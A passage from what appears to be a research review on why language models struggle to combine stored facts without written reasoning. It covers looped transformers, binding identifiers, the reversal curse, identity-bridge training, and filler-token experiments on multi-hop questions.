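- It could keep one store of facts and use it twice, as in f(f(Bob, mother), boss), which takes 21 facts per person.
- It could keep one store for first steps and another for second steps, as in f₂(f₁(Bob, mother), boss), which takes 42 facts per person.

Using one store twice is cheapest, but a network that never returns to its lower layers can't do that in a single forward pass.

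Earlier work had found that fully trained transformers hold at most about 2 bits of facts per parameter. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose calculated how many bits each network must be holding under each of the three schemes and compared the results with that limit. The scheme with two stores fitted the limit far better than the other two.

The fit is suggestive, and they claim no more than that. It tests the 2-bit limit and the storage scheme together, and their own networks held only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts. They also trained a classifier to read the bridge entity from the networks' internal states, but it failed even in networks whose capacity and test results matched two stores. The held-out tests are more convincing. They held out seven different parts of the joined questions, such as particular first or second steps, and the results looked consistent with two stores every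 time. Some very small networks never learned to chain the facts and kept memorising every joined answer separately, although chaining would have let them answer more questions.

### What a plain fact teaches the upper layers

During training, an unpractised fact passes through the upper layers every time the model reads it as a plain statement. Zhang and colleagues asked why that isn't enough. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 plain facts and 273,600 joined questions, then tested it on four kinds of new joined questions. In the table, a *practised* fact appeared in joined training questions, and an *unpractised* fact appeared only as a plain statement. The last column shows results for a looped version of the model, discussed below.

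| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | near 0% | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | near 0% | 84% |

The standard model can start from a fact it has never used in a joined question because of how it represents the bridge entity. For example, if it represents Stevie Wonder the same way whether it reaches him from "Superstition" or from "You Are the Sunshine of My Life", what its upper layers learned to do with him after one song will also work after the other.

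Zhang and colleagues tested this with a version of activation patching that succeeds if the answer stays the same. In a joined question, they replaced the bridge entity's state at layer 5 with a state for the same entity from a different plain fact. In the running example, they would replace the Stevie Wonder state from "Superstition" with the one from the other song and check whether the model still answered "Lula".

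Early in training the swap usually broke the answer. Later, swaps using practised facts began to work, at about the time the model learned to answer new pairings of those facts. Swaps using unpractised facts began to work later still, as the model learned to answer questions that start from an unpractised fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using that position. Swap success and accuracy rose together, which doesn't prove that shared representations cause the model to answer correctly, though it is hard to see how it could answer questions that start from an unpractised fact without them.

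None of this helps when the second fact is unpractised. When the model learns the plain fact, the lower layers find "Lula" by themselves, so the upper layers learn only to pass the answer on, not to look it up.

Two measurements support this account. In the first, Zhang and colleagues looked for one fixed linear formula that converts the state at layer 5 into the state at the last layer. The formula worked almost perfectly for plain facts, as expected if the upper layers only pass on a finished answer, but much less well for joined questions. In the second, they blocked the final position from attending to the earlier position of the needed entity. For plain facts, this did great damage in the lower layers and little in layers 6 to 8. For joined questions, it hardly mattered in the lower layers but brought accuracy almost to zero in layers 6 to 8.

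The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained layers 6 to 8 on the unpractised facts after ordinary training, presenting each fact as internal states for the entity and the relation instead of as words. The model still had no training on joined questions that used these facts, but its accuracy on both failing kinds of question rose substantially, so the lower layers must already have been supplying what layers 6 to 8 needed. This extra phase took 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training.

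### Reusing the same layers

The extra phase works only if the researcher knows which facts need it and which layer to start from. Looping removes both requirements. Zhang and colleagues gave the bottom four layers and the top four the same weights, so any fact available on the first pass is also available on the second. Wang and colleagues had already shared weights this way in 2024. Their model learned to use unpractised facts, but much more slowly than it learned new pairings of practised ones.

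In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, looping raised accuracy from near zero to 97% when the second fact was unpractised, and to 84% when both facts were. An appendix to the paper reports only 60% accuracy for the shared-weight model when both are unpractised, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The looped model also needed about a third as many training steps.

Storing facts in both halves of the network isn't enough, because the state from the first pass must also resemble the inputs the layers have learned to process. Zhang and colleagues compared the state for the bridge entity as it enters the second pass with the state the model builds from the entity's written name in layer 1. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped model, on a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction, and almost exactly 0 in the standard model. A standard model's internal state for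 Stevie Wonder is therefore almost unrelated to the state it builds from his name in layer 1.

They also tried to get the benefit without sharing weights, by feeding the representations of written facts directly into layer 5 during training. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the second fact was unpractised, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when the first fact was unpractised. Training the two halves separately raised the 6% only to 25%.

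The looped models still did well on real facts, but less so. Zhang and colleagues took about 16,000 facts from Wikidata, centred on 100 well-connected people. A looped GPT-style model correctly answered 79% of questions with an unpractised second fact and 66% of those with two unpractised facts. A looped Llama-style model scored 74% and 62%. They chose this part of the database because it is unusually dense, so they could train on 7.2 joined questions per fact. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 joined questions per fact for one existing set of questions built from Wikipedia, which is too low for models to grok.

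There are reasons to doubt how far looping carries over. Zhang and Chen found that it didn't help with unseen bridge entities when the model had to predict every token. The shallowest looped model, with four layers, reached only about 10% accuracy when both facts were unpractised. In the same artificial world, training a model to write out the bridge entity works better than looping, with nearly 100% accuracy on the hardest kind of question. A later section covers looping in larger models.

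### Do the steps happen in order?

All of these accounts assume that the model finds the bridge entity before the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question this for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on two-, three- and four-hop questions from *MQuAKE*. For each question that a model answered correctly, they recorded the earliest layer where Patchscopes could read the first bridge entity at the starting entity's position, and the earliest layer where it could read the answer at the last word.

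| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge entity | Llama 3 8B: answer | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

With two hops, the bridge entity can be read before the answer, as expected, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. With four hops in Llama 3, the answer can be read before the first bridge entity, so the model can't have derived the answer from that entity in layer order. Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. Among individual Llama 3 questions where both entities could be read, they found that the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

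They propose that recall is probabilistic. The early layers recall many associated facts at once, at several positions, and these can include facts from late in the chain. Attention in the upper layers then selects the facts relevant to the question. On this view, a hop-by-hop order is only the most likely path, and an early trace of the answer at the last word can influence the final choice, much like an intuition. They would explain back-patching as a boost to facts that the early layers had recalled too weakly.

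The averages support the inversion less than its name suggests. Only one of the six is inverted when the answer is compared with the first bridge entity, and the GPT-J averages keep the expected order at every length. The earliest readable layer is also easily skewed, because Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, and common names such as countries can turn up by accident. When Liu and colleagues filtered out the least relevant text, the inversion in Llama 3 remained, but under one of the two filters the averages became almost equal, at 5.8 and 5.9 layers.

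The model may not use an answer that can be read from its early layers. Liu and colleagues disrupted states one at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the last few words did more harm than disrupting them at the starting entity, and the harm grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the same disruption at the last few words did much less harm. So the early answer had little influence in Llama 3, the only model where it appeared, on average, before the bridge entity.

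Where the early answer does matter, it may be a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section. *MQuAKE* doesn't guard against these shortcuts, unlike the SOCRATES questions of Yang and colleagues. Studying only correct answers probably makes the problem worse for long chains. If a model can rarely work through four hops, a large share of the four-hop questions it gets right will be ones it didn't need to work through.

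The inversion results are therefore evidence against the idea that models always answer in layer order, and not every correct answer to a long question should be treated as a chain of lookups. They weaken the explanation of why two-hop questions fail much less. That explanation assumes only that, when the model has no direct route to the answer, its upper layers must be able to look up a fact starting from an internal state. Liu and colleagues' analysis of failures is compatible with this. When the model knew every individual fact but got the combined answer wrong, later facts in the chain were harder to read from its internal states than when it answered correctly.

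These results weaken the idea that the bridge entity arrives too late. In the small models it arrived on time and in the right form, but the models still failed because their upper layers had never learned to use it. Only half of the larger models tested showed a clear delay. The upper layers of large pretrained models may hold usable copies of some facts but not others, which would fit the uneven results across types of question. Applying Zhang and colleagues' method of retraining only the upper layers to a large model would be a good test of this. If it fixed the failures on questions about years and didn't change the successes on questions about countries, missing second copies of facts would be the likely cause of the failures.

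## How models link a fact to the right entity, and where the link breaks

The explanations of the second lookup so far assume that the network represents Stevie Wonder the same way in both facts. It can get from "Superstition" through him to Lula only if the representation it retrieves from the first fact matches the one it needs to look up the second. In the standard model that Zhang and colleagues trained, the internal states for Stevie Wonder in these two roles were almost unrelated.

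Neuroscientists call a general version of this difficulty the *binding problem*. Separate parts of the brain respond to colour and shape, so someone looking at a green square and a blue circle needs a way to link the green to the square. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber argued that artificial networks generalise poorly because they can't flexibly combine information spread across many units.

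Within a prompt, a language model has to track which fact belongs to which entity, using temporary links that exist only in its internal states. Across its training text, it has to treat an entity as the same thing wherever it appears, even though the facts about it come from different documents and change the weights at different times. Models handle the temporary links well when there are few of them, but they are much worse at the lasting links across documents.

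### Tags that link the items in a prompt

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, a *binding identifier*, and adds it to the internal states of both members:

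state at "Alice" = Alice + person tag 1

state at "France" = France + country tag 1

To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose tag matches hers.

If tags work by addition, a researcher can swap them by arithmetic. Feng and Steinhardt averaged over many prompts to estimate the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs. They added that difference to one state and subtracted it from the other, which swaps the tags but leaves the people and countries unchanged. They tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters.

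| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Between both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping the tags on one side makes the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping them on both sides restores the right answers, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Replacing the tag differences with random changes has almost no effect.

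The tag doesn't simply record a word's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the signal that encodes each token's position in a transformer, so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. They found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and tags from one kind of task worked in others. In one question-answering task, however, the models linked the items in a different way.

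### Long lists and swapped answers

Two pairs are easy to keep apart, but Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups of items. Earlier researchers had concluded that models find the answer by its place in the list. On this account, a model asked what Ann loves works out that she is in the second group and retrieves that group's food. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspected that models also use other methods, and they built pairs of prompts to tell the methods apart.

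| Place in the list | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The right answer to prompt 1 is tea. The researchers ran prompt 2, copied the internal state at its last token just before the model fetched its answer, and put that state into the run on prompt 1. The new answer depends on what the copied state contains:

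- If it contains a place in the list (the second), the model should answer "jam".
- If it contains the word from the question (Ann), the model should answer "ale".
- If it contains a direct pointer to the answer (pie), the model should answer "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use all three routes, which they call *positional*, *lexical* and *reflexive*. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 20 groups in the list, position almost alone determined the answer for the first and last groups, but did so in only about 20% of cases for the middle ones. Wrong answers for the middle groups clustered around the correct position, which suggests that the model tracked position only roughly.

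Attention only draws on the current and earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the state at "Tim" can't include the tea that follows. Searching for "tea" therefore can't lead to Tim's state, so the model needs another way to answer "Who loves tea?", such as a pointer. In line with this, models relied on pointers when the answer came first in its group and on the lexical route when it came last.

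A copied pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from a copied answer, "pie", so the researchers changed the food in prompt 2 to cod, which doesn't appear in prompt 1. When they copied the state from the layer before retrieval, the model didn't answer "cod", because the state held only a pointer and prompt 1 had no cod for it to point to. When they copied the state from the next layer, the model did answer "cod".

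The three routes combine in a simple formula. For each group *i* in the list,

score(*i*) = positional weight × (a bell curve centred on the place) + lexical weight (if *i* contains the word from the question) + reflexive weight (if *i* contains the pointer's target)

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. With fitted weights, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. Predictions from place alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

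When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical route weakened and the place signal became nearly useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may be one reason models tend to overlook material in the middle of long texts.

### Linking one person to another

All these questions need one step, from a person to the item that goes with them. The birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, adds another step while keeping every fact in the prompt. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, such as Ann. Three more link three other people to the first three, for example by stating that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The model then has to complete a sentence that stops before Bob's birth year. The prompt is about 100 tokens long, and picking one of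 the three years at random scores 33.3%.

Allen-Zhu ran the test on 64 models trained from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Some were transformers and others were *linear models*, which replace attention with a running memory of fixed size. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other model scored within five points of chance. If a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, a score of 50% means it works out about one question in four.

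The models could link names to years. All of them scored at least 99% when given five people's birth years in the prompt and asked about one person. Memory is also an unlikely cause of the failure, since a transformer keeps every token available and the text is only seven sentences long. Other attributes, such as cities and colleges, gave similar results.

Allen-Zhu doesn't describe this as a binding failure, and it may not be one. A model could fetch 1987 while reading "the same year as Ann" and attach it to Bob immediately, or it could wait for the question and do two lookups in a row. We can't tell from the low scores whether the model lacks the link from Bob to Ann or has it but can't go on to look up Ann's year.

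The low scores also come from models that are small by 2026 standards and had only learned to predict text. The large open models that Detkov and colleagues tested had no trouble with two-hop questions like these, so the low scores probably reflect how late in training models gain the ability more than a lasting limit. Yu and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, but their small test is too weak to change this conclusion.

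### Facts that run in only one direction

Binding learned during training is harder to observe because the links are in the model's weights. The best-known sign of a problem is a failure to reverse a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Some facts always gave the name first and others always gave the description first, with 30 rewordings of each. These are the results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters.

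| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a fact was reversed, Berglund and colleagues found no detectable difference between the probability models gave the right name and the probability they gave other names. This suggests the models hadn't learned even part of the reversed fact. More data didn't help, and neither did additional facts that appeared in both orders.

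"The Reversal Curse" found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given that parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though a question counted as correct if any of ten attempts succeeded. It knew that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4's training may have taught it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But LLaMA models without any such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

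Models can conclude that B is A when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the problem lies in how the weights store the fact.

Two-hop questions are closely related, because they also require a model to use an answer as a starting point. To get from "Superstition" to Lula, a model has to start from Stevie Wonder, the answer to the first hop. To get from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Tom Cruise, it has to start from a person who appears in its training data mostly as an answer.

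### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that models fail at this change of role, and they propose two causes.

A transformer can represent the same entity inconsistently. When Stevie Wonder's name is in the text, the lower layers combine its tokens into a state that represents him. When the model has to predict his name, the state that represents him forms in the upper layers. Nothing in the transformer's design makes these two states alike, so what the model learns about him when his name is the answer may not connect with what it learns when his name is in the text.

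**Entanglement.** A network can't store a new fact in an entity's state directly, because that state is produced afresh from the weights each time the name appears. Training changes the weights, and other names share those weights. For two entities *a* and *b* in the same training step, Wang and Sun derive the change in the state of *a*:

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

Here η is the step size, L is the training error, and α and β measure how strongly each hidden unit responds to the two names. The first term is the correction that *a* needs. The second is the correction meant for *b*, which also changes *a* in proportion to how much the two names activate the same units. Training on a fact about one person called Smith would therefore disturb the model's facts about an unrelated Smith, because they share a surname.

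To test the argument, Wang and Sun first replaced names with a learned list of numbers for each invented entity, which the model took directly as input. They trained standard transformers on some facts in both directions and on other facts, about different entities, in only one direction, then tested the missing directions. They scored the results by *mean reciprocal rank*, which is 1 when the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second. Networks with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.975. These scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun report the best score each run reached on the test facts at any point in training, but the models had clearly learned to reverse facts.

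Then they put the names back, giving each entity a first name and a last name. Ten entities shared each first name, and ten shared each last name. Standard transformers, whatever their depth, now reversed 0.0% of the facts.

### A model built to keep its concepts straight

Wang and Sun next redesigned the model to remove the two suspected causes. They based it on the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 and which predicts an internal representation of what comes next instead of the next token. In their version, a lower module turns each name into a state for the entity, and an upper module predicts the state of the answer. Training pulls this prediction toward the state the lower module builds from the answer's name and pushes it away from the states of other entities. An entity therefore has the same representation as a starting point and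 as an answer.

Unlike standard models, this model could reverse facts. Its performance dropped as the researchers added layers and as more entities shared a name. When 20 entities shared each name, the deeper models' performance fell to nearly zero. Wang and Sun interpret this as a sign of entanglement, which should build up from layer to layer.

Making the network wider, so that names overlap less, helped a little. Replacing the last layer of the lower module with a *memory layer*, a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to any one name, helped much more. Capacity doesn't explain the difference, because the wide standard module had almost as many parameters as the memory layer (61.1 million against 61.4 million). A standard transformer with a memory layer still failed, so keeping entities apart helps only once each entity has a consistent representation.

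Reversal also let the redesigned model chain facts. Suppose it learns separately that X is 5, that Y is 3 and that X plus Y equals Z. Adding 5 and 3 gives it the fact that 8 is the value of Z, which it has to reverse to "Z is 8" before it can use Z in the next step. On problems with up to about 6,500 such facts and an answer three steps away, the model did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts and could reason at length. The comparison is weak evidence of general ability, because Wang and Sun built the model for this kind of problem.

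They don't present the design as a general solution. They had to know in advance where in the network the entity's state would form, and the memory layer assumes that each name belongs to exactly one entity, so it would hinder learning when an entity has two names.

### What would count against the argument

Most of Wang and Sun's evidence comes from changing the network in the way their argument suggests and finding that it could then reverse facts. Such changes can work for other reasons. The argument is also hard to refute because they propose two causes, so if a model with consistent representations still fails, the failure can be attributed to entanglement. The clearest counterexample would be a standard transformer that reverses facts it has seen in only one direction, while its states for an entity as starting point and as answer remain unrelated. A model that failed even with consistent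 and well-separated representations would also count against the argument.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found something close to the first case. They studied a known remedy for the reversal curse, training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, a BERT model trained this way reversed 86.4% of the facts and a Gemma model 45.0%, while ordinary training reversed almost none. Both models dropped to 0% when the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, so a model apparently has to be trained to produce an entity before it can give that entity as an answer.

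In the successful models, the internal state for a fact stayed far from the state for its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the differences between pairs of states, but it couldn't tell whether a pair was a fact and its reverse or a fact and some other fact. They conclude that the models had learned two separate entries rather than one fact that works both ways.

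This shows that success at reversal isn't proof of a unified concept. It does less damage to Wang and Sun's argument, since they already regard such training methods as a way around the problem. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared states averaged over 20 whole facts, rather than states for the same entity in its two roles.

A simpler rival explanation is that a model trained to predict text from left to right is never trained to go from the end of a sentence to its beginning. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this. It reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A new way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, found that models had learned what an inverse relation means but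 failed because of the order in which they had seen the facts.

But reading order can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Sun's transformers also predicted only the end of each fact from its beginning, yet they learned to reverse facts once each entity was a single symbol. Reading order may explain why ordinary training doesn't link the two roles, and binding may explain what is missing as a result.

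### Teaching a model that an entity is itself

If a model fails because it doesn't treat an entity as the same thing in both roles, the most direct remedy is to teach it that. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* does this with the *identity bridge*, a set of training examples that amount to "Stevie Wonder is Stevie Wonder". The examples add no new information, but they let small models combine separately learned facts.

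To see what had changed inside the model, Lin, Chen and Xu ran the first fact, took the model's internal state at the end of it, where the bridge entity should be, and put that state in place of the bridge entity's written name in the second fact. If the model treats the state and the name as the same entity, it should continue to the right answer. On joined questions it hadn't trained on, the model failed this test completely when trained without the identity examples and succeeded when trained with them. They explain that when the two facts are separate tasks, a network can learn Stevie Wonder as an answer and Stevie Wonder as a starting point as two unrelated symbols and still make no errors in training.

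*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves this for a simplified network. Without identity examples, the entity's representations in its two roles stay almost at right angles, and the network can't answer joined questions even though it has learned each individual fact. Adding identity examples makes the two representations line up, and the network can then answer those questions. Zhang and colleagues' measurements, mentioned at the start of this section, show a similar pattern.

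The identity bridge works less well when each starting entity has more relations, and so more possible chains. Lin, Chen and Xu found that accuracy was almost perfect with one relation but fell steadily as they increased the number to nine, both in GPT-2 and in networks built like LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma.

The remedy also works somewhat differently from how the binding account suggests. Lin, Chen and Xu proved that it succeeds even in a one-layer network that can only add up the contributions of the words in the question, and so can't do two successive lookups. Training tends to settle on weights with as little separate structure as possible. The identity example links Stevie Wonder to his own name, and the second fact links him to Lula. The simplest way to link "Superstition" to him is to reuse that whole pattern, which also links "Superstition" directly to Lula, the answer, even though the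 model learned the facts separately.

Lin, Chen and Xu found signs of the same thing in pretrained models. After fine-tuning on single facts, the joined questions a model answered correctly tended to be ones where it had also become more likely to give the answer without the middle relation in the prompt, as in "the novel was born in the city of". Stronger pressure toward small weights, or smaller starting weights, improved accuracy on the harder tasks. Both changes also brought the model's internal state after the first fact closer to its state when the name is written out, which looks more like real two-step processing.

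Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reversal in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented married couples. When trained only on facts like "Alice's husband is Bob", the model correctly answered almost none of the questions about Bob's wife. Adding identity examples to the training data raised that to about half.

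Examples like "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" did. That sentence nearly states the reversed fact, with a description of Bob in place of his name. The model also tended to copy the name it was given, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

Accuracy also depended on name length. It was close to 100% when each person's name was a one-token number, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. That fits Wang and Sun's finding that reversal is easy for single symbols and hard for names made of shared pieces.

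### Too late, or in the wrong form?

The previous section's explanation was that the bridge entity appears in layers that can't look up the second fact. The binding explanation is that it appears in a form that doesn't connect with that fact. Both predict that the model will answer each part of an ordinary two-hop question correctly but fail when the parts are joined. Both also predict that writing out the bridge entity will help, because a written name enters at the bottom layer in the form the model handles best. Looping can't distinguish the two explanations either, because it removes both obstacles.

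The reversal curse partly distinguishes a shortage of layers from a binding problem. A reversed question needs only one lookup, so a shortage of layers can't be the cause. A binding problem explains both the reversal curse and the failure to combine facts, though reading order is a serious alternative explanation for the reversal curse.

The best test for two-hop questions is to take the bridge entity's state after the first lookup and feed it into the layers where the second fact is available. The model should then succeed if the state had only arrived too late, but still fail if the state has the wrong form. Lin, Chen and Xu's transplant failed until they added the identity examples, which suggests that the states had the wrong form in their small models trained from scratch. In large pretrained models, Biran and colleagues' back-patching repaired some failures by moving states to earlier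 layers, so at least some of those states must have had a form that the earlier layers could use.

Pretraining may explain the difference. Lin, Chen and Xu found that OLMo 2 learns during pretraining to repeat a word it has just read, and so gets much of the identity bridge from ordinary text. A small model trained only on bare facts never has to repeat words this way.

However, representing the bridge entity consistently isn't enough for a model to combine two facts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model came to represent the bridge entity the same way whichever fact had led to it, but still failed whenever the second fact was unpractised. This doesn't contradict Wang and Sun, because the result concerns the entity's state after different first facts, not whether its state as an answer matches its state as a written name. But retraining only the upper layers, which left the bridge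 entity's representation unchanged, repaired much of the failure. That is hard to explain if the representation were the only obstacle.

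## Whether more internal computation closes the gap

If a model fails to combine facts because it can't do enough computation before answering, extra computation should help even when it writes no steps down. Engineers can add computation by putting *filler tokens* after the question, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. These tokens carry no information, but they give the model more positions to compute on before it answers. Engineers can also loop the network, so that its internal states go through the same layers again.

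Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps as looping does. Every filler token passes through the same stack of layers as the rest of the text, and each state can draw only on states from lower layers. Adding filler tokens therefore doesn't increase the number of layers a computation can pass through between question and answer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that researchers saw no benefit in 2023 when they replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, and that a year later others got small transformers to use the dots, but only after special training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then found that the strongest models of 2025 do better with filler text even though they weren't trained to use it.

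### Questions that are hard to guess

In January 2026, Greenblatt reported results on a new set of joined questions. Each starts from a fact whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number or a famous person's age at death. This number is the bridge entity that identifies the second fact. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Others use the number to find a chemical element, or a US state by the order in which it joined the union. Some add a third hop, such as from the state to its motto or from a prize winner to their birthday.

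Numbers make good bridges because text about technetium, for example, is unlikely to mention the 1943 chemistry prize. Greenblatt also chose question types with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%, and applied the same rule to the intermediate numbers. The set excludes phrases such as "the 17th US president" because they are so familiar that a model may treat them as a name, which would turn two hops into one.

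Missing knowledge explains little here, at least for Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the joined questions when it could reason in writing. When models had to answer immediately, the results were much lower:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler counting to 300 | 31% | 7% |
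| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler counting to 300 | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. Newer models weren't always better, and Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Still, the best models in the SOCRATES tests had composed only 5% of questions whose bridge entity was a year, so 60% on questions linked by a number is a large advance.

If each extra hop were equally likely to fail, Gemini, which scored 60% on two hops, would score 36% on three and 22% on four. Its three-hop score is close to that prediction, but its four-hop score is far below it. This fits a network that can do two lookups after the first and then runs out of layers. Harder facts may also contribute, because most of the four-hop questions go through a prize winner's birthday or the number of counties in a state.

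The choice of facts affects the scores. On a set of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt's tentative explanation is that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award.

The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain. Google doesn't let users turn off this model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might still have gone unreported, and Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The four-hop results make this less likely, since a model that was reasoning in writing should have solved many of those questions.

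### What filler and repetition add

Filler tokens nearly doubled Opus 4's score on two-hop questions and Gemini's on three-hop questions. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Neither method adds layers, so some of the original failures must have had a cause other than too few layers. On three-hop questions, though, filler raised Opus 4's score only from 5% to 7%, so extra tokens may help little when a model has too few layers for the whole chain.

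Repetition probably helps because a model can attend only to earlier text. When it first reads "the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", it hasn't reached the atomic number that determines the year. When it reads those words again, it can use what it computed at the end of the first copy.

### Facts side by side and facts in a chain

In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that models would still be unable to combine facts without written reasoning by 2026. The test was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. A harder version is to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got that right 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did.

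Greenblatt built larger sets of both kinds of question, and the contrast held up. Opus 4.5 added two facts correctly 85.7% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. This adds only a lookup from a number to an element, which Opus 4.5 does almost perfectly as a separate task. The harder set also leaves out atomic numbers from the facts to be added, but that can hardly account for Opus 4.5's 78-point drop.

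This matches the results from the small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained, which could compare facts they hadn't practised combining but couldn't chain them. The task here requires chaining, because the model can't look up the element until it has the sum.

Small errors also do more harm in a chain than in a sum, because an intermediate result that is off by one leads to the wrong element. Models were better at adding several independent facts than at following a chain of the same length, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt expected. When Gemini added six facts, with totals typically near 300, it came within 10 of the right answer about 75% of the time.

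To see how much of the difficulty comes from memory, Greenblatt put the facts into the prompt. A table for each hop listed every possible entry, such as all the physics prizes by year, so the model only had to match strings. With the tables and the question repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, no model did better than chance on four hops. Detkov and colleagues found the same contrast in open models, which could follow the chain when they didn't have to retrieve the facts from their weights.

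### What happens at the filler positions

The models Greenblatt tested are closed, so nobody outside the companies can look at their internal states. Brauer and colleagues used two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and first checked that filler helps them too. Their four tasks range from adding a number to a recalled fact to solving a chain of equations with made-up variable names.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
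|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 54%, 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Last letter of a state capital's name, or a similar two-hop question | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the extra positions are useful only after the model has read the question. Another large open model, from the Qwen family, gained only a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

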